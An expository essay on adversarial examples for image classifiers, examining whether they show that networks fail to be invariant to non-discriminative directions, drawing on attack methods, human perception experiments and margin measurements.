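# Why adversarial examples contest the assumption that classifiers are invariant to non-discriminative directions

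## Classifiers, small perturbations and the expectation of invariance

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are now neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled images, computes a loss (a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Researchers then measure the network's ordinary accuracy, the share of images kept out of training that it labels correctly. On some standard tests, this is now close to 100%.

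An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier's answer changes but a person's does not. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, and no training method has yet eliminated them. They are a security problem, and they are also hard to reconcile with the common expectation that a good classifier responds only to changes that bear on the class.

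Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. CIFAR-10 contains very small colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and the usual task on it has a thousand classes.

### Images as points, classifiers as boundaries

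A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Treating these 3,072 numbers as coordinates makes the picture a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An MNIST digit is a point in 784 dimensions, and a standard ImageNet input, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, is a point in 150,528. A direction in such a space is a pattern of changes across all the pixel values, and most directions look like static when drawn as pictures. Brightening the whole picture moves the point in one direction, and adding a faint checkerboard moves it in another.

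For an input x, a network computes a score fₖ(x) for each class k and predicts the class F(x) with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. On the boundary between classes k and j, the two classes' scores are equal. An image's margin is its distance to the decision boundary. Its margin in a given direction, or in a subspace (a set of directions and their combinations), is its distance to the boundary when it can move only along that direction or within that subspace. A classifier is invariant along a direction if its prediction stays the same however far the input moves that way. Real networks are at best approximately invariant, meaning that the margin in that direction is large relative to the margin in other directions.

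The size of a change to an image is usually measured in one of two ways. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so no value may change by more than about 3% of its range. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give 512 as the expected squared distance between two random points in this space, so two such points are roughly 22.6 apart.

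With these terms the formal definition is short. Take an image x with correct label y. An adversarial perturbation δ is a change for which

F(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen measure, ε is the size limit, and x + δ still has valid pixel values. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a doctoral thesis, sets out two ways of looking for one. An attacker can fix ε and find the δ that raises the loss most, or can drop the limit and find the smallest δ that changes the answer. The size of that smallest δ is the margin. Neither version contains the clause about people. The limit on size stands in for it, and Modas calls the whole exercise of formalising adversarial examples ill-posed, because what a person can perceive is subjective.

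### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They had expected a network that recognises objects well to be robust to small perturbations, because a small perturbation cannot change what the object is. To test this, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it that label. They could only approximate the smallest change, but the search succeeded for every image they tried and every network they studied, from small MNIST classifiers to AlexNet, an ImageNet network.

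Random noise does less damage than the perturbations found by the search, even when the noise is much larger. On MNIST, perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

Transfer, the tendency of an example made against one network to fool another, surprised the group most. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then made perturbations against a network from the first half and enlarged them to an average distortion of 0.1. A differently built network from the same half misclassified 98% of the perturbed images, and a network from the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size produced error rates under 3%. At their original size, around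 0.06, the perturbations transferred much less well, with error rates of 26.2% and 5.9%. Much of each perturbation is therefore specific to the network it was made for, but the rest works on a network that shares no training images with the first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of a single training run.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed at the cause, suggesting that adversarial inputs may be like the rational numbers, so rare that a random draw almost never hits one, yet present next to every image.

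### Finding perturbations and training against them

The searches that people use today rely on the input gradient. This is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

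δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the parameters and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The attack changes every pixel value by the full allowance ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. They explained why such tiny steps suffice using a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, a perturbation that matches all their signs shifts the total by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the allowance per pixel stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the attack stronger with projected gradient descent, which repeats it in small steps. After each step, the method recomputes the gradient and pulls the image back if it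 has left the allowed range around the original. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final loss was nearly the same each time. They took that as evidence that no other method based on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, an inner step attacks the current network and produces the worst perturbations it can find within the limit. An outer step then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels. As a formula, training looks for

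min over θ of the average, over labelled images (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training computes a new attack for each batch, because the network has changed since the last one. Training on these worst-case perturbations reduces errors under attack far more than training on random noise. In the early MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed by a one-step attack. One-step adversarial training cut that to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times the computing time of an ordinary one.

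### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly both before and after any permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may cause more errors.

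RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. As of April 2026, its list for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit includes a normally trained network with an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% ordinary and 44.04% robust accuracy. The top network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and has 93.68% and 73.71%. The robust scores are upper bounds because further attacks can lower them. The next network on the list, for example, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% ordinary and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a network that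 the leaderboard does not list.

The best robust accuracy is about 75%, on a dataset of ten classes and thumbnail-sized pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best ordinary accuracy of 99.5% on the same dataset. Making networks robust also lowers their ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at this limit with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

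Some of a classifier's measured errors under attack occur because the attack has made the image's label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that their best network misclassified and found that some no longer looked like their original class. People rejected the label "horse" for one altered picture of a horse, for example. An image that has changed class for human viewers is not an adversarial example, however small the perturbation is in ℓ∞ norm. From this small study, the group estimates that people would also score only about 90% on the attacked test set. On that estimate, bad labels explain roughly 10 of the 26 points by which their network falls short of perfect accuracy, and the other 16 are real failures. Larger networks and more data are unlikely to remove those failures soon. By the group's extrapolation, matching people on CIFAR-10 would take about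 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

### The expectation of invariance, and the footnote that contests it

The simplest reason to expect a classifier to ignore small changes is that its input has limited precision. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for a classifier's output to differ when every change is smaller than this precision, because a camera would have discarded those differences. They then changed the classification produced by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest bit of the encoding.

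A more general argument starts from the data and applies to perturbations of any size. A direction is discriminative if the data distribution along it differs between classes, and non-discriminative if it carries no information about the class. If an image's position along some direction doesn't change the probability of any class once the rest of the image is known, a classifier that always picks the most probable class will give the same answer wherever the image lies along that direction. A classifier that responds to this position gains no accuracy and risks letting irrelevant variation move some images across the decision boundary. Invariance to non-discriminative directions is in this sense part of classifying well, and one would expect a network with 99% accuracy to have most of it.

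In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) reason that since tiny perturbations flip a network's answer, its decision boundary must lie "alarmingly close to any input sample". They note that this contradicts the common belief that a successful classifier is invariant to non-discriminative information. They aim to show that networks build boundaries only along discriminative features and are invariant in every other direction. In a footnote to that aim, they call such invariance desirable in any classifier, but add that the existence of adversarial examples for neural networks "contests the idea of it being a reasonable assumption".

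The footnote is odd because the same paper lists among its contributions a rigorous confirmation that networks are approximately invariant to non-discriminative features. Its introduction also suggests, citing earlier work, that adversarial perturbations may be discriminative features of the training set. Modas, a joint first author of the paper, kept the footnote almost word for word in his thesis two years later. He softened the sentence above it, changing what the paper had set out to show into something to investigate.

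An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer without altering anything a person would use to name the object. If such a perturbation carries no information about the class, then the network is not invariant to non-discriminative directions. Anyone can confirm that the two pictures show the same thing by looking at them, and that the answer changed by checking the network's output. But looking at the pictures cannot establish that the perturbation carries no information about the class, because that claim concerns the distribution of the data.

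## What counts as a direction that should not matter

Set out in steps, the argument against invariance is short:

1. An adversarial perturbation leaves the class of an image unchanged for people.
2. So the perturbation moves the image along a non-discriminative direction.
3. The perturbation changes the classifier's answer.
4. So the classifier is not invariant to non-discriminative directions.

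Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. The doubtful inference is in step 2, from what people see to what the data contain.

### Three senses of "matters"

A direction matters to people if moving an image along it changes what they call the image. It matters in the data, or is "discriminative", if the classes have different distributions along it. It matters for the classifier if the decision boundary is close in that direction.

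A direction can be imperceptible to people and still carry information about the class. Suppose that every cat photograph in a collection comes from one camera, and that a fault in this camera makes every second pixel brighter by 1/255. No viewer would notice, but a classifier could identify the cats from the pattern alone. A direction can also be visible but uninformative. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes two artificial classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The noise is easy to see but carries no information about the class, and a linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave it almost no weight.

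Step 2 also treats a perturbation as if it lay entirely along one kind of direction. Any perturbation is a sum of parts along different directions, and a part too faint to notice may lie along a direction that separates the classes very well. The argument works only if the part that changes the classifier's score lies along non-discriminative directions.

The main explanations of adversarial examples differ on where this argument fails, if it does. If perturbations consist of non-robust features (patterns that predict the class, but that a small worst-case change can reverse), step 2 is false, because the classes do differ along those directions and people don't use the difference. Researchers who argue from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces also reject step 2. They think almost every image has some misclassified input close by, whatever the classifier has learned, so a perturbation's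 small size is no evidence that its direction is irrelevant. An explanation based on off-manifold directions, along which natural images hardly vary, is compatible with all four steps. Step 2 is then trivially true, since a direction without variation carries no information, and the mistake was to expect training to make a network ignore it. Interference between stored features is also compatible with the whole argument, and would explain why its conclusion is true. Only experiments on people can test step 1.

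### Invariance along a line and stability in a ball

Step 4 is also ambiguous, because invariance can be stronger or weaker. A classifier F is exactly invariant along a direction v if F(x + tv) = F(x) for every input x and every number t, while approximate invariance requires only a relatively large margin. A classifier is invariant on average over a set of perturbations if a random perturbation from the set seldom changes its answer. The early MNIST experiments with random noise showed that invariance on average guarantees little.

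Robustness differs from exact invariance, which concerns a single direction but holds at any distance. A classifier is robust in a ball around x if F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ of size at most ε, whatever its direction. A classifier can be invariant along thousands of directions and still change its output within a tiny ball because it is sensitive to one other direction. It can also be robust in a ball around every image in a dataset and still have a decision boundary just outside each ball in every direction.

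Checking directions one at a time from a given image doesn't establish stability either. For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs outputs A if x₁x₂ is less than 1 and B otherwise. Starting from (0, 0), moving along either axis never changes the output because the product stays at zero, but moving diagonally changes it to B at (1, 1).

An adversarial example proves only that a classifier is unstable in a ball.

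### A classifier that is invariant in all but one direction

A linear classifier with two classes makes this concrete. It computes a score

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a list of D weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The sign of the score decides the class. If a direction v is at right angles to w, then w·v = 0, and so

s(x + tv) = s(x) + t(w·v) = s(x)

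for every x and every t. There are D − 1 independent directions like this. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that makes 3,071 directions of exact invariance and one, along w itself, in which the boundary lies at distance |s(x)|/‖w‖₂. If that distance is small for most images, then most images have adversarial examples, in spite of all the invariance.

Whether such a classifier violates the expected invariance depends on w. If w is the only direction in which the classes differ, the classifier ignores every direction it should ignore, and step 2 of the argument is false of its adversarial examples. If w has a component along a direction that carries no class information, the classifier responds to something irrelevant, and the conclusion is true of it. Adversarial examples can be found in both cases, so finding them doesn't show which case applies.

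The linear classifier also shows why random noise is so weak. A randomly chosen direction is usually nearly perpendicular to w, so the boundary is typically about √D times as far away in that direction as it is along w. For D = 3,072, that is a factor of about 55.

Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this difference. Take D = 3,072, let every weight be +1 or −1, and allow each pixel value to change by 8/255. A perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by

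3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, the average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7.

Both perturbations have the same size in ℓ∞ and in ℓ2. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise fails because the noise has an expected effect of zero on any fixed set of weights, so in many cases the network gets an example no harder than the original.

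Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a signed step of 0.25 per pixel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily along the sign of its gradient, a deep network's class scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial examples to the rational numbers.

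The linear account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Any perturbation that is large enough and points roughly along the gradient will work, so there are many of them, and networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made against a deep network. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near certain learned points, the figure was 54.3%.

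### What is wrong with the linear account

Whether a shift of 96 is large depends on the size of the scores. Tanay and Griffin objected that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ordinary score w·x also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the ratio between shift and score stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by about 50, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel. The change was no less visible on the large images.

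Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on how ε compares with the difference between the classes at each pixel. Suppose that the average image of one class lies 0.02 above the midpoint wherever the weight is +1 and 0.02 below it wherever the weight is −1, that the other class is the reverse, and that each pixel value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The only discriminative direction is then the direction of the attack. A single pixel value would identify the class about 53% of the time. All 3,072 together give an average score of 61 with a standard deviation of 14, and the classifier errs on about one image in 200,000. Yet the aligned step, which shifts the score by 96, flips more than 99% of the answers (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). If the difference were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the average score would be 307 and the same step would flip almost none.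 High dimension matters here because it lets a classifier become very accurate by adding up differences smaller than ε.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity is not sufficient for adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none. For their half-noise images, moving along w turns the right half from black through grey to white. At the boundary, the image looks halfway between the classes to a person too, and beyond it the image does belong to the other class. They further objected that the perturbations against linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those against GoogLeNet are invisible and look like fine-grained noise. An explanation of the MNIST perturbations therefore doesn't obviously explain the GoogLeNet ones. They proposed instead that a boundary can tilt towards directions in which the data hardly vary,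 and so pass close to every image without making the classifier less accurate.

Goodfellow and colleagues had the shift growing in proportion to the number of inputs, D, for weights of a fixed average size. But typical weights shrink as D rises, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers usually start training from random weights with a variance of about 1/D, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The average size of the weights is then proportional to 1/√D, so the worst-case shift grows only as √D. In the example above, weights of ±1/√3,072 reduce the aligned shift from 96 to 1.7 and the random one from 1.7 to 0.03, so the aligned shift is still 55 times as large.

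Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, the vulnerability of most common network designs grows as √D, where D is the input dimension. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, though stronger penalties on large gradients weakened it and eventually removed it. Tanay and Griffin found that image size made no difference, but they tested a linear classifier trained on digits, whose weights line up with the digits. With random weights, an ordinary image's contributions to the score largely cancel while an attacker's add up, so the gap widens with D. When the weights line up with the images, both sums grow together. The experiments on trained networks suggest that ordinary training doesn't fully produce this alignment in deep networks.

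I would keep the arithmetic of the linear account and drop the claim that it is a sufficient cause.

The sums are correct and show why a tiny aligned change has a larger effect than a random one, but they don't show whether a real network's weights follow directions that carry class information.

### Do people respond to the perturbations?

If an adversarial example must by definition leave a person's answer unchanged, step 1 cannot be false. But the images that researchers call adversarial may or may not meet that condition. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) avoided this definition in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They counted an input as adversarial if someone had designed it to cause a mistake, because defining adversarial examples by departure from human judgment would rule out adversarial examples for people.

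The researchers made perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the image as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people then saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut visual processing short, and chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the image, and the flipped versions changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

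Participants made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants for each pair of classes, and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The perturbations might have caused these mistakes merely by covering up useful detail, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures of neither class, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs, so the perturbations did more than cover up detail.

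Brief viewing makes the original object hard to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with unlimited time generally still named the original class, and concluded from this that they had fooled participants without changing what the images showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with flipped perturbations. They accepted that some of the effect under brief viewing might come from hidden detail.

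The main experiments removed the time limit and the need for large perturbations, with limits on pixel changes ranging from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. Each participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because both versions showed the same object, participants couldn't choose based on the object itself.

| What the two versions were | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval) |
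|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like and less cat-like for networks | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat" and towards a different class | 389 | 55–57% |

"Cat" stands here for several classes, and guessing would give 50%. The comparison between two target classes is the most convincing, because people chose differently from the same pair of images depending on which class they were asked about, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted image could not explain. At the smallest perturbation limit, 2 levels out of 255, people in this comparison chose the image perturbed toward the named class on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

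The effect is reliable but tiny. At the smallest perturbation limit, it is about two extra choices in a hundred. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even at the largest limit of 16. Step 1 therefore holds if it is only about the answers people give, but not if it claims that the perturbations have no influence on people.

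That influence is more relevant to step 2. If a perturbation towards "cat" makes people slightly more inclined to call an image cat-like, and its mirror image has a smaller effect, then the perturbation is not arbitrary with respect to cats. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If those patterns differ between classes, part of each perturbation is discriminative and step 2 is false. This is an inference from behaviour, because the experiments don't measure the distribution of the data. The inference is also partial, since the responses of people and of a separate network to particular images correlated at only 0.13 to 0.29.

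Earlier studies with more conspicuous images show how much the experimental design can affect the results. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to images that included television static and collages of features. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed most of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour and on the limited choice of labels. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' paired photographs are much less open to this criticism, because the images in each pair show the same object in nearly the same colours.

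### When small changes do alter what people see

People's answers aren't constant across a whole ℓ2 ball around an image either. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw perturbed ImageNet pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine classes. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of up to 30, which on 150,528 values is a typical change of about 8% of the range per value. Random perturbations of that size don't change people's answers, and perturbations made against a normally trained network hardly changed them. But with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

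On average, perturbations of this size do not change what people see, but some perturbations within the size limit do. The altered pictures have come to look like something else, so they are not adversarial examples for people in any troubling sense. They show that a size limit cannot guarantee step 1, whose truth depends on which network the perturbation was made against. For normally trained networks, which the argument against invariance is mostly about, step 1 is well supported.

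Newer work has mostly moved away from studying how faint perturbations affect people. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied networks that they had fitted to brain scans of four people to predict activity in the visual cortex. Perturbations of ℓ2 size 5, which a pilot test found too faint to notice, greatly changed the predictions of models built on standard networks, but changed those of models built on adversarially trained networks much less. McNeal and Ratan Murty tested only these models and did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed images, and they say the effect of such noise on real brain responses is unknown.

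Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how closely classifiers trained to be stable in small balls around images agree with people. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit. On the pictures made to divide it from another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about what chance would give, while the majority vote of other participants predicted those choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures about which all ten viewers agreed. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time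 on average, and participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures lie outside the small balls around photographs that adversarial training covers, so they don't bear on step 1. Nothing in that training determines which changes a classifier should ignore outside those balls.

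## Measuring where a trained network is invariant

To find which directions a network ignores, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured each image's ℓ2 margin in one subspace after another, which gives a profile of the decision boundary around the image. Neither the network's accuracy nor a collection of adversarial examples is enough to identify these directions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched for the boundary with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would then lie, and repeats this until the label changes. The attack can be confined to a subspace S by keeping only the part of each gradient that lies in S. Every measured margin is an upper bound on the true margin, because DeepFool may have missed a nearer part of the boundary. This matters most for the large margins, on which the case for invariance depends. The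 researchers chose DeepFool because attacks that need more computation generally find very similar perturbations. They let pixel values leave the valid range because they were measuring distances and didn't need realistic images.

### A dataset with one informative direction

With artificial data, the experimenter decides which directions are discriminative. Each sample in the first test is a list of 100 numbers. The first number is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, with ε = 5, and the other 99 are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation of the whole dataset then keeps the informative direction, u₁, from coinciding with any single input. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a plain network with ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 samples, and it made no errors on test data. They measured the margins of 1,000 samples for this network and for logistic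 regression, a linear classifier.

| Where the change may lie | Deep network, median margin (5th to 95th percentile) | Logistic regression, median margin |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction u₁ | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 (30.68–229.5) | 192.98 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 27.90 (17.21–80.61) | 12.08 |

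The linear case explains why the margins in the noise differ so much. A linear classifier's margin in S is its score divided by the length of the part of w that lies in S. A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise contains about √(3/99), or 17%, of the length of the noise part of w, so the margin there should be about 5.7 times as large as in all 99 directions. This predicts 220 for logistic regression and 71 for the deep network. The measured 193 and 102 are reasonably close, given that each comes from one random subspace and that the deep network isn't linear. A random subspace of the whole space also has a small component along u₁, which is enough to lower the deep network's margin from 102 to 27.9.

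Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network creates a boundary only along u₁ and is approximately invariant in all other directions. The figure of 102 overstates this invariance, because an attacker need not stay within three of the 99 noise directions. When the attacker can use all 99, the margin is 12.36, about five times the margin along u₁.

The noise in each sample has a typical length of √99, or about 10. Exchanging one sample's noise for another's moves the sample by about 14, and the perfect test accuracy shows that such exchanges don't change the network's answer. But a well-chosen change of 12.36 or less changes the answer for half the samples, and a change of 4.85, half the length of the noise, is enough for one sample in twenty. These changes carry no class information by construction, so the conclusion of the argument against invariance is true for this network. However,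 the changes are much larger than those needed along u₁. They are also unusual as noise, since 12.36 in a single direction is more than 12 standard deviations.

Part of this sensitivity comes from having a finite training set. In 10,000 samples, each noise direction correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and a classifier learns these correlations. In their supplement, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyze a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and takes one training step. Its weights are the sum of all samples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Along u₁ every contribution to the sum has the same sign, so the weight grows in proportion to the number of samples N. Along a noise direction the contributions mostly cancel, and the weight grows only as √N. If the classes lie 2.5 from the midpoint, the margin in the noise should be about 25 times the margin along u₁. The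 measured ratio is 15 for fully trained logistic regression and 5 for the deep network. Even a linear model would have finite margins in the noise, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out, but the margins of their logistic regression control are three times as large there as the deep network's. Chance correlations alone are therefore unlikely to explain the deep network's sensitivity.

The stated construction doesn't match the margin along u₁. With classes at +5 and −5, a boundary halfway between them would be 5 from every sample, but the margin in the table is 2.5, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe as ε/2. The proof in the supplement uses the same construction as the main text, and Modas repeats both the table and the ε/2 in his thesis. Most likely, the experiments placed the classes at ±ε/2, so that ε was the gap between them. Logistic regression's margins along u₁ are all close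 to 2.5, which fits this explanation well. The comparison between directions is still valid in either case, because each model's margins all come from the same trained instance.

### Margins by spatial frequency

Nobody knows the discriminative directions of real photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad gradations of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine textures that change from pixel to pixel. They measured margins in blocks of neighbouring frequencies, from lowest to highest.

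On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were much more even, which suggests that the network used patterns at all frequencies, including some too fine for people to see. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) similarly reports, from the frequency content of attacks, that a normally trained ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, though it relied more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models compared.

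Large margins at high frequencies might come entirely from the network design. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. The swap is reversible, so it destroys no information, but it makes photographs look almost like static. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins swapped too, so the network design can't be the only cause. It probably still has some influence, because the new margin profiles were not exact mirror images of the old ones. The networks also learned the swapped images less well, except on MNIST. Accuracy fell from 93.03% to 91.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.15% to 68.12% on ImageNet, where the researchers stopped training early to save computing time.

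They used CIFAR-10 to test whether small margins mark directions that carry class information. They kept only the lowest 16 by 16 of its 32 by 32 frequencies, a quarter of the total, and trained networks on these blurred images. The networks became invariant at high frequencies. A network first trained on the ordinary images also became invariant there after a few more epochs (passes through the data) on blurred ones. The small margins at high frequencies therefore depended on what the training images contained there.

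| Network design | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained on blurred, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 85.16% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 85.47% | 46.99% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 89.67% | 27.45% |

Training on blurred images lowers accuracy on ordinary ones by three to five percentage points. Networks trained on ordinary images lose far more accuracy on blurred ones, because blurring moves an image along high-frequency directions in which these networks have boundaries nearby. DenseNet-121 is the most accurate of the three designs on ordinary images but the least accurate on blurred ones, at 27.45%. All three learned from the same images, so the images alone don't determine how much a network relies on fine detail. Training choices also affect this reliance. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that L2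 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, suppresses a network's use of high frequencies. The penalised network performed better on low-resolution images but worse on images with added Gaussian noise.

Blurring has a weakness as a test of invariance to uninformative directions, because it removes all high-frequency variation along with the class information. The network never has to learn to ignore anything at those frequencies, and the L2 penalty (weight decay) that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used in training shrinks any weights that the data leave unused. Only the artificial dataset tests a network on directions along which the data vary but carry no class information, and the network's invariance to those directions was modest.

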